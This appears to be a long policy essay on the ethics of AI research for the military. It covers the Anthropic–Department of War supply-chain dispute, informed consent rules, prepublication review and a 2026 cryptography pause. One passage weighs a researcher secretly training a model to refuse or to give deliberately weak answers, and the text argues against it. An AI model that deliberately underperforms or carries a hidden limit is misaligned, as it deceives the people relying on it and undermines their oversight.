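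The Department could object that it already has lawyers, inspectors and courts, and that a model is unreliable at assessing legality. The second objection is a good one, because a search might be lawful only with a warrant, and the information available to the model often doesn't show whether there is one. A sensible design would let an authorized person override the refusal and would record who did so and why.

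Who holds the override also matters. Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. Giving the override to the Department's own lawyers would meet that objection and still leave a record for investigators.

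#### When people disagree about the refusal

Reasonable people may disagree about whether an agency should use a model to track thousands of Americans by combining legally purchased location records. Existing law may permit this while a company's policy forbids it. A researcher has no special authority to settle the question, and settling it secretly is the worst option.

It would be wrong for a researcher to secretly train the model either to comply or to refuse. Training it to comply removes a protection that the company may have promised to the public. If the researcher secretly trains it to refuse, or to give deliberately weak answers, the people who rely on it are deceived. This would also confirm the fear of officials such as Michael, who warned in a March 2026 memorandum that a model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

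The researcher should instead write down what the change would do and which requests it would affect, then take that account to someone with the authority to decide. Contested limits can change quickly once they reach someone with that authority. When OpenAI's February agreement drew a backlash over surveillance, its chief executive, Sam Altman, approached the Pentagon, and the two sides agreed on extra protections within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the decision goes against the researcher, they can ask for different work or leave.

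### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic and the Department argued at the highest level over certain uses of Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control.

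The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the Department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. The Department had accepted the prohibitions for some time and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In the fall of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei thought Claude could not yet be relied on for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing laws were not written to address what AI made possible, and that the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

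At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier could hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company until the evening of February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply the model without limits, which would mean treating it as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

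Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access requested. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. The formal determination followed on March 3.

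Another incident had increased the Department's distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about the use of its technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and before the designation Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

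The Department then found other suppliers. Michael told CNBC that relying on one company would have been irresponsible, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Vincent reported that by September the Department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

#### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Department had relied on two laws. A federal court in California reviewed the designation made under a 2010 procurement law. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, reviewed a second designation made under a 2018 supply chain security law. Only that court may review designations under the 2018 law.

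On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system, and she found no evidence of such a risk. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Department had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The day after the designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that officials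 had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment's protection of speech.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no hidden switch for turning Claude off. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges answered that the military will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one's behavior through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits its customer dislikes.

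The rulings can coexist because the legal definitions differ, but the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. majority, which argued from the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and the Department still gave it one of the 2025 prototype contracts. The Department acted against Anthropic only after the company rejected a contract term. That is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute. It is weaker evidence about why the response was so severe, because Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons that the risk had grown. The Department also didn't need to forbid its contractors all business with Anthropic if it only wanted a different supplier.

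The California ruling remained in effect after the appeals decision, and the designation under the 2018 law also stands (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). As of November 20 the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to do so, since it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive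 in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters choose a president, Congress writes the laws and controls the money, and courts can stop illegal acts, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own limits, the rules for American forces would depend on which company's software a unit used, and an enemy might benefit from a restriction that no legislature had approved. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a research group that supported the designation, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain.

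The technology makes the uncertainty worse. A model's makers influence what it will do in situations no one has tested, whereas a rifle maker's opinions don't affect whether the rifle fires. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the appeals hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Even a commander who trusts the company's intentions may reasonably want a supplier that has agreed to the same terms as the customer.

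On the other side, a free country does not normally force people to build things they believe are unsafe or wrong. The maker also knows things about the product that the customer may not. If engineers think a model will sometimes mistake a farmer for a fighter, a minister's legal authority to order its use doesn't make it more accurate. Laws also lag behind technology. A rule written on the assumption that officers would have to read each file may offer little protection once a model can read all of them. Anthropic stated its limits openly in a contract, and the Department could go elsewhere, as Hegseth himself pointed out.

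The safety argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. More testing could eventually show whether a weapon is reliable enough, and military evaluators could check the company's claims. Mass surveillance could be wrong even if it worked perfectly, so a company that refuses to support it is making a political judgment. The company is entitled to make that judgment about its own work, but the judgment deserves no special deference from the government.

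The effect of a refusal also depends on whether the government has other suppliers. If only one company could supply a capable model for classified networks, its refusal would come close to deciding policy. Once several companies had agreed to the work, Anthropic's refusal decided little beyond its own conduct. The better conclusion is that the government may choose what it lawfully does and whom it buys from, and a maker may decline the work. Neither right requires the government to punish a supplier that has been open about its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made a similar distinction when it said the Department was free to pick another vendor.

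### The company's duty and the researcher's

A company can negotiate terms, publish them, go to court and survive the loss of a contract. An individual researcher mainly controls the accuracy of their own work and whether to keep doing it. A company and its researchers can reach different conclusions without either acting badly. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic "in Their Personal Capacities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. OpenAI had by then taken the classified work that Anthropic refused. The employees could disagree with their companies without sabotaging anything.

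Working for a company with published limits does not settle a researcher's own duties. Anthropic's two prohibitions still allowed work that some of its staff might find wrong. As The Intercept noted, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used the company's models in bombing Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A researcher who agreed with both prohibitions would still have to decide whether to improve a model for choosing targets, knowing that the company might never learn how a particular strike went wrong.

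A company's right to demand a limit from a customer does not by itself entitle a researcher to impose that limit. Anthropic told the Department what it would not permit, so the Department could respond. If one engineer secretly trains a limit into a model, nobody has that chance. The hidden limit could also hurt the engineer's colleagues, because under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, the Department can exclude a supplier for interfering with a product's function even if the motive was good. Researchers who want to preserve a safeguard therefore have both moral and practical reasons to get it approved and written down.

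Civilian researchers can usually resign, but military doctors often cannot. This weakens a researcher's excuse of only following instructions, although someone whose visa depends on the job may have less freedom to leave than a well-known scientist with savings. After a researcher resigns, other people still rely on the system. During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one. A departing researcher can similarly give a successor a full account of the model's known faults, so that users don't discover them during an operation.

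## Whose consent is needed, and can it be given?

Researchers who want to be loyal to the people their work affects would find this easier if they could ask for those people's consent first. Scientists who study people normally seek informed consent, which a person gives freely while understanding what the research is, who will use it and what the risks are. In 2007 the American Anthropological Association's board doubted that people in a war zone could give it. Military AI also affects many people whom nobody could ask for consent.

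### An interview with soldiers present

Most American research rules build on the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services reproduces the text on its web page *Read the Belmont Report*. The report divides consent into three elements: the person must have the relevant information, understand it, and be free to refuse.

Suppose a social scientist working for an army wants to know why two families in a village are fighting over a canal. She arrives with an interpreter and eight armed soldiers, and asks a farmer whether he will talk to her.

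She should tell him the purpose and the risks, and that he can withdraw at any time. She can honestly say that her commander wants to keep insurgents from exploiting the feud. But if her notes go into an archive that other agencies can search, as the Human Terrain teams' notes did, she doesn't know who will read his answers next year. She also can't promise to delete them if he changes his mind.

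The patrol can stay for forty minutes, and the researcher has to explain her study through an interpreter. The Belmont Report warns against rushed explanations that leave no time for questions. The farmer may never have met a researcher, and a foreigner who comes with soldiers and asks who owns which field probably looks to him like an official or a spy, whatever she calls herself.

The farmer's freedom to refuse is the weakest of the three. Nobody has deliberately threatened him, so he has not been coerced as the Belmont Report defines the term. But under the report, pressure from people in authority, especially those who can punish, can also make consent less than voluntary. The farmer can't tell whether the soldiers will take a refusal as a sign that he supports the insurgents. He may also talk because he hopes the army will dig him a well. And the insurgents may punish him for being seen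 with the patrol, a risk that began when the patrol stopped at his door, before he could consent or refuse.

Consent in a war zone may still be possible. The Belmont Report discusses prisoners, who also live under other people's control, and notes that barring them all from volunteering would be disrespectful too. The farmer may badly want someone to hear about the canal. Peacock and colleagues were more pessimistic, calling efforts to gain consent in militarized regions "at best problematic, and at worst corrupt".

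*Escorted Ethnography*, a defense of the Human Terrain System, argues that the program did more for Iraqi and Afghan informants than the association's condemnation, which offered them no alternative. That may be true, but helping informants doesn't establish their consent, because people can benefit from an interview they never felt able to refuse. Doctors sometimes treat unconscious patients without consent, but they do so for the patient's sake, whereas the army wants the interview mainly for its own purposes.

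### The rules, and the work they leave out

US agencies apply the Belmont principles through a shared regulation, the Common Rule of 1991. An institutional review board must approve a study of people before it begins, weighing the risks and checking how the researchers will obtain consent. At least one board member must come from outside the institution. Anthropologists often find these boards a nuisance, but Peacock and colleagues advised them to welcome a board's review in secret government work. They thought anthropologists should treat a sponsor who refused such a review as "suspect (or dreadfully naïve)".

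Secret studies got separate attention after the Cold War. In 1994 President Clinton appointed a committee to examine reports that the government had conducted unethical radiation experiments on people. It found that the government could still classify human research and carry it out in secret, according to *Building Public Trust*, an account of the official response. Clinton's own answer was a memorandum to the agencies, which appeared as the Federal Register's *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). He told them to propose stricter terms for classified studies:

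- Researchers could never skip informed consent.
- They would have to tell subjects that the project was classified and, with narrow exceptions, which agency was paying for it.
- The review board would include a person from outside government with a security clearance.
- Any board member who opposed a project could appeal its approval to the head of the agency and then to the White House science director.

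Agency heads would also have to approve each project personally, and the government would publish a yearly count of secret projects and their subjects. The committee had gone further and asked for a panel made up entirely of outside experts and citizens.

Agencies were supposed to issue final rules within a year. When they revised the Common Rule twenty years later, they still described these terms as something the memorandum "calls for", which suggests that the rule had never incorporated them. The Defense Department's own instruction does have a section on classified research.

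#### The 2018 exclusion

Under the revised Common Rule (the 2018 requirements), operations that an agency has authorized for intelligence, defense or other national security missions do not count as research. Each agency decides for itself which activities qualify. The agencies explained this in the Federal Register (2017). About 60 public comments had discussed this exclusion or a similar one for criminal justice, and most opposed the exclusions. Several commenters thought the exclusions contradicted Clinton's memorandum. The agencies replied that the Common Rule had never covered such operations and that the memorandum dealt only with research.

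Some exclusion of this kind is unavoidable. An intelligence officer can't ask a suspect's permission before intercepting a call, and it is not a review board's job to approve a patrol's questions about a roadside bomb. The exclusion is harder to apply to work that is both an operation and a study. According to the same explanation, ethnographic work still counts as research when its findings apply to a whole community. The canal interview fits that description, but it also supports a military mission, so the army could determine that it is an operation.

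If the army classifies an interview as an operational activity rather than research, no board reviews it and the Common Rule doesn't require consent. The stricter terms in Clinton's memorandum on classified research would not apply either, because the memorandum uses the Common Rule's definition of research, and the yearly count of classified projects would leave the interview out. The agencies say that operational activities do not include research, but this offers little reassurance because the agency that wants the work done also decides how to classify it.

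During the Cold War, US soldiers near the same atomic blast could have quite different rights, depending on whether their presence was labeled training or research. The National Academies' *Ethical, Regulatory, and Cultural Considerations* summarizes a workshop talk on these tests by Jonathan Moreno, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania. Between 1948 and 1963, the US military deployed more than 200,000 men at above-ground atomic tests. Scientists gave many of them radiation badges and tested the urine of some pilots who had flown through the mushroom clouds. Officially the men were there for training, so nobody treated them as research subjects. A smaller group took part in "panic studies", in which psychologists watched soldiers take their rifles apart and reassemble them within minutes of an explosion. Those soldiers were research subjects and gave their consent.

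The Department of the Air Force reads the exclusion more narrowly. Its *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) reprints the Defense Department's instruction, which limits operational activities to those carried out "solely" in support of the military mission. The Air Force adds that human research aims at generalizable knowledge and so is never solely operational. On this reading, a scientist can't avoid review by calling a study an operation, but could still claim that the project wasn't seeking generalizable knowledge.

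Even when consent rules apply, they can be waived in wartime. During the first Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration let the military give troops a drug against nerve gas without the consent normally required for an unapproved use. According to Moreno, the agency later told Congress that its business was approving medicines, not fighting wars, and that it was not going to refuse the Defense Department.

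### Can researchers agree to work whose use they don't know?

The Belmont conditions also make sense for the researcher, who should know what the work is for, understand it, and be free to turn it down. Compartmented work makes it difficult for the researcher to know what the work is for.

Peacock and colleagues found it hard to see how anyone could ethically study people under such conditions, because the researcher may have no say in how others apply the findings and can't tell subjects what the risks are. They called it a "gross abdication of scholarly responsibility" to go ahead without questioning this. They hadn't heard of any such project at the time, but admitted that they probably wouldn't have.

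The Belmont Report lets researchers withhold some facts from subjects if the study requires it, the hidden risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling subjects afterward, when appropriate. Researchers who don't know how others will use their findings can't judge the hidden risks, and secrecy may prevent them from ever explaining the study to its subjects.

Only part of this applies to an alignment researcher who improves a model without knowing its missions. Often there are no research subjects to inform. The researcher still doesn't know how the model will be used, but that can't be enough to condemn the work. Someone who makes a model less likely to invent facts could not list everything people will do with it, at a bank or in an army. If that made the work unethical, most basic science would be unethical too.

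The argument is much stronger when somebody knows the use and hides it. Suppose a manager asks a researcher to improve how well a model matches faces in poor light, and says only that the work is for "an identification task". The manager knows whether the task is finding hostages or choosing people for air strikes. A researcher who would accept the first and refuse the second has been denied that choice.

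It seems that a researcher can agree to a range of uses without knowing each mission. A researcher who is told that a model will support logistics and intelligence analysis, but not targeting, has agreed to a definite set of uses, as long as someone would tell them if that changed. But if the only description is "all lawful purposes," the researcher has agreed to almost anything the government's lawyers approve. People may knowingly accept those terms, but they can't later claim that a lawful use surprised them.

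Peacock and colleagues did describe work closer to AI research, in which anthropologists were recruited to help build computer models that predicted behavior for policymakers. The commission thought these models could affect human lives and that it was unclear how the ethics code applied to them. In any case, researchers can consent only for themselves, and the people on whom others use a model have not consented to its use.

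### The people affected by military AI

#### Service members who test or use a tool

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had reached more than 1.3 million users when Apollo Research wrote its 2026 memorandum on insider risk. The Marine Corps had made it the standard AI platform for the whole service.

Service members can give real consent in a formal study if the researchers recruit volunteers, keep commanders out of the room, and make sure that nobody is penalized for refusing. In daily use, however, employers normally choose the software. People in uniform have agreed to follow lawful orders, but that agreement doesn't extend to relying on equipment that nobody has tested properly.

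Trials in the field fall between the two. Under the Defense Department's instruction, neither operational testing nor surveys used only to help officials judge a program count as human research. A lieutenant who tries an AI planning tool in an exercise while evaluators record every mistake may therefore have no right to decline and no review board to turn to. If the Air Force treats such a trial as research, the trial's designers must describe how it meets each of the Department's ethical principles for AI, and if scientific review is required, the reviewers must consider whether the designers have done so.

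When service members can't refuse to use an AI tool, independent testing has to provide much of the protection that consent normally would. The testers should not answer to the manager who wants the tool fielded. Users should also know what the testers record about them, and be able to report a fault without damaging their careers.

#### People whose data trains or feeds a model

Apollo Research cites reports that developers have fine-tuned models (trained finished models further) on Department of War data. AI agents that personnel build on GenAI.mil may also work with the Department's most sensitive unclassified data. Apollo Research does not say whose records these are.

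The Department could ask its own staff before training a model on their messages, but it could not ask a person named in an intelligence report without revealing that the report exists. Someone who let a weather app track their phone did not agree to let a broker sell the record to an army. Peacock and colleagues described a similar betrayal, in which an anthropologist reuses old fieldwork for a purpose that the people studied never heard about. Consent is also harder to withdraw once a model has been trained, because deleting a record from a model is much harder than deleting it from a database.

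The main substitute for consent is law that limits what agencies may collect and reuse. That law has gaps, which is partly why the surveillance terms in AI companies' contracts became contentious in 2026. OpenAI's added wording on purchased personal data protects Americans but not foreigners. The research rules offer some help. Under the Defense Department's definition, a person becomes a human subject when an investigator "generates" identifiable private information about them, which seems to cover using a model to identify people from anonymous records. But the rules apply only to research, and improving a product for one customer may not count. An independent reviewer would need to see the data before training begins, since removing it later may not be practical.

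#### People a system identifies or targets

AI systems reportedly also identify and rank targets in live operations, according to Apollo Research. US Central Command has reportedly used Anthropic's models this way in Iran.

An army can't get consent from the people its attacks endanger. It can't warn a fighter that it has selected him as a target, and it doesn't need an enemy's permission to fight. Nearby civilians haven't agreed to the danger. Their protection comes from the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

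Public authorization can add to this, but more for some people than for others. When a legislature approves domestic surveillance, the people being watched can vote against it if they know about it. Iranian families whose children died in an American strike had no vote in the United States. They have to rely almost entirely on the law, which can help them only if investigators can establish what happened. That requires a record of what the model recommended and what the officer saw and decided.

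Several of the terms Clinton proposed for secret research in 1997 could help, because they don't depend on anyone's consent. A government could put a cleared outsider on the body that approves a targeting system, let that person appeal its decisions, and publish each year how many such systems it uses. But under Clinton's proposal the final appeal went to a White House official, so the executive branch would still have judged its own work. A court or a legislative committee would be more independent, though neither could act fast enough to stop a particular strike.

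## What may a researcher inside a program publish?

An investigator trying to find out why an AI-assisted strike killed civilians will need to know how the targeting model performed in tests. The researchers who ran those tests may know exactly where it failed, but most would need permission to publish that. What they can publish depends on the agreements they signed, who paid for the work and who owns the model.

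### What a clearance holder signs

Everyone who gets access to classified information in the US signs a nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312. Signers promise not to reveal classified information without authorization and to check with an official if they are unsure whether something is classified. The promise normally lasts for life. People who enter compartmented intelligence programs also sign Form 4414. They must submit for approval any writing that contains compartmented intelligence or describes activities related to it. The agency is supposed to answer within 30 working days.

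This duty to submit writing is called prepublication review. In *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit described it as a way for agencies to redact "classified or otherwise sensitive information" before publication. By that description, a reviewer may cut some unclassified material.

Suppose a researcher tests models on a classified network for two years, then moves to a university and drafts a paper on how models behave when they detect that they are being tested, using only examples from public models. The researcher would still have to submit the draft for government review if it described the earlier work. Even if it didn't, a careful lawyer would probably advise submitting it, because the government might see a connection that the researcher had missed.

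The penalty for skipping review can be severe even if the writing reveals no secrets. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp published *Decent Interval*, a book about his CIA service in South Vietnam, without submitting the manuscript for review. When he joined the agency in 1968, he had promised not to publish "any information or material relating to the Agency" without approval, during his employment or afterward. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

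Snepp lost by six votes to three. The Court placed his profits in a constructive trust, which treats money gained by breaking a trust as belonging to the party betrayed. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. He also had to submit his future writing for review. The majority reasoned that an author who relies on his own judgment may reveal something that only the agency can recognize as harmful. The CIA's director had testified that some foreign sources stopped working with the agency after this book and others like it. The majority added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without a signed agreement.

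Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that no law authorized this remedy and that a book without secrets had not harmed the confidentiality the agreement was meant to protect. The majority's argument is stronger for compartmented work than Stevens allowed, because researchers who know only one part of a project can't reliably tell which details would give away the rest. But the same argument would justify reviewing almost anything they write for life.

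#### The challenge to lifelong review

In April 2019 five former employees of the security agencies sued to end the prepublication review system. The system covers millions of intelligence employees and military personnel, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment reference site, one plaintiff, Mark Fallon, had submitted a book to the Defense Department and alleged that reviewers made cuts to spare the CIA embarrassment. Another plaintiff, the former Marine officer Anuradha Bhagwati, had published a memoir without review and feared sanctions.

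The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit (Niemeyer, 2021). According to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*, the court found the review systems "reasonable" and clear enough about what authors must submit and what reviewers may remove. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 23, 2022. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Intelligence Agencies' Unconstitutional Censorship Systems*, the institute's director, Jameel Jaffer, accepted that the government may protect real secrets but objected that the system "sweeps too broadly".

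Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who works on such cases, told Federal News Network that reviewers have every incentive to cut too much. They may lose their careers if they let a secret through, but risk nothing by deleting a harmless paragraph. McClanahan pointed out that authors can still sue over particular cuts, and advised them to keep careful footnotes showing reviewers what is already public. Alignment researchers could often cite public sources this way, since much of the field's work is online.

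### The opposite rule for fundamental research

Scientists with unclassified federal grants work under a different rule. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If an agency thinks national security requires control, it must classify the work, and it is supposed to consider classification before it awards the grant. It can't restrict what scientists report about unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

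Researchers can sign away much of this protection. A standard clause in Defense Department contracts forbids contractors to release unclassified information about the contract without written approval. The clause exempts fundamental research, but only if a contracting officer has determined in writing that the project qualifies. Some sponsors ask for a month or two to comment on a draft, and universities usually agree. Many universities refuse to give a sponsor the right to approve the draft, because under that arrangement the work may no longer count as fundamental research and export controls may apply to it.

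AICRAFT, a small alignment project that DARPA funded in 2026, looks like a favorable case for publication. It fell under budget category 6.1, and since 2010 the Defense Department's policy has been to treat 6.1 research as fundamental, with rare exceptions. But participants had to enter a subcontract with AE Studio, the company running the project. In the public discussion of the offer, someone asked who would own the results, what would happen to the data and code, and what publishing would require. AE Studio answered several other questions there, but not this one. The subcontract presumably settled the matter. A researcher who receives the project's report doesn't necessarily have the right to publish it, so applicants had good reason to find out the terms beforehand.

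### Several restrictions on the same result

Revealing classified information can be a crime, but other restrictions can apply to unclassified results. Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled technical data, is material that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Someone who releases it may lose a job or a contract, and may also face penalties under the law that protects it. Proprietary information belongs to a company, which protects it through employment contracts and trade secret law.

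Suppose a researcher finds that a model summarizing intercepted messages starts inventing details once a conversation grows long. The messages in the test are classified. The agency marks the report as controlled because it describes a flaw that an enemy could exploit. The report's explanation of the flaw depends on how the company trained the model, which is a trade secret. Even if the agency declassified the messages, the researcher couldn't publish the report without clearing the other two restrictions.

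The researcher might be able to reproduce the fault with invented messages and a model that anyone can download. Other scientists could then study the fault, though the paper might still need review. But readers would not learn that the military's system has the fault, and that fact matters most to the people whose messages the system misreports.

### The cryptographers' dispute with the NSA

Cryptographers have argued with the government about publication for almost fifty years. Until the 1970s, government agencies did most of the serious work on codes in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year three researchers at MIT devised RSA, which came to protect much of the internet.

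In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell. He warned that researchers who shared cryptographic work with foreigners might violate the arms export regulations, which treated cryptography as a munition. Meyer wrote as a private member and didn't mention that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. A Senate committee later concluded that the letter was his own idea.

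It still frightened people. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper that it had offered to readers of Scientific American. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend Hellman, a professor, more easily than his students, so he presented the students' work at Cornell while they stood beside him. Nobody prosecuted him. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment.

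The government also used patent law that year to impose a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted the order within months, after his university protested. In a speech in early 1979, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called for some control over what researchers published because he feared that open work would help other countries break American codes and protect their own messages from the agency.

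The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. In February 1981 the group recommended a compromise in which authors would voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing. The NSA could ask for changes and an advisory committee could consider disputes, but the author would make the final decision. Davida, the only member to dissent, thought that even voluntary restraint would damage a field that was making civilian communications safer.

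Some authors took part, but many ignored the scheme. The agency objected to only a few of the papers it received. The scheme faded during the 1980s as cryptography became an international field with its own conferences, where review by one country's spy agency made little sense. Inman kept pressing scientists in general for restraint, and in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel replied that the country gained more security from scientific progress than from secrecy in universities. Reagan issued his directive on fundamental research three years later.

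An author's freedom to refuse meant less if the author's employer depended on the government. In 1989 Xerox, a large federal contractor, sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle, one of the former students whose work Hellman had presented at Cornell. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and the company agreed. The paper became public only because a reviewer gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online.

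### The cryptography pause of 2026

AI companies were still publishing attacks on ciphers in the summer of 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. It also described a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

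Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly for fear that China might steal the work.

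Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said all three companies had complied, Anthropic from October and Google from November. VandeHei was less sure that all three had. The same sources said the NSA was considering further rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

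In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and they were not publishing their methods or the exact timing of their discoveries. They did not mention a pause, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument against one, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

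*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. Goldwasser supports holding back a dangerous finding while people assess it and repair their systems. But cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and failed, and a pause means fewer attempts. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this view is common among cryptographers and much older than the company.

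The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery that nobody has made. That argument works only if rivals are well behind. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Geo News that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". Another source told the outlet that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a two-month pause uses up most of the lead.

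The 1981 scheme let the author decide whether to publish. In 2026 the companies agreed to the pause, and the government appears to have asked them rather than their researchers. A researcher who disagrees can do little without resigning, much like Merkle at Xerox. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when, and researchers may agree with him.

Foreign researchers may lose more. One of the sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and no longer be allowed to see it. In a similar case in January 1987, the US government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by three researchers in Israel who had already presented the work abroad. Officials withdrew the order within weeks, but the AI companies' foreign staff may fare worse because the models and records are on their employers' computers.

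A first look would also give the NSA a conflict of interest, because it protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. If it learned of a weakness before anyone else, it could warn the public or use the weakness for spying. In this case it warned people on December 2, when it urged a faster move to newer encryption, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Outsiders can't tell how long the agency had known, because the companies are withholding the dates.

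### What government testers publish

The same questions apply to governments' tests of AI models. The US testing center once published a fair amount. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. In September 2025 it published a detailed, critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research.

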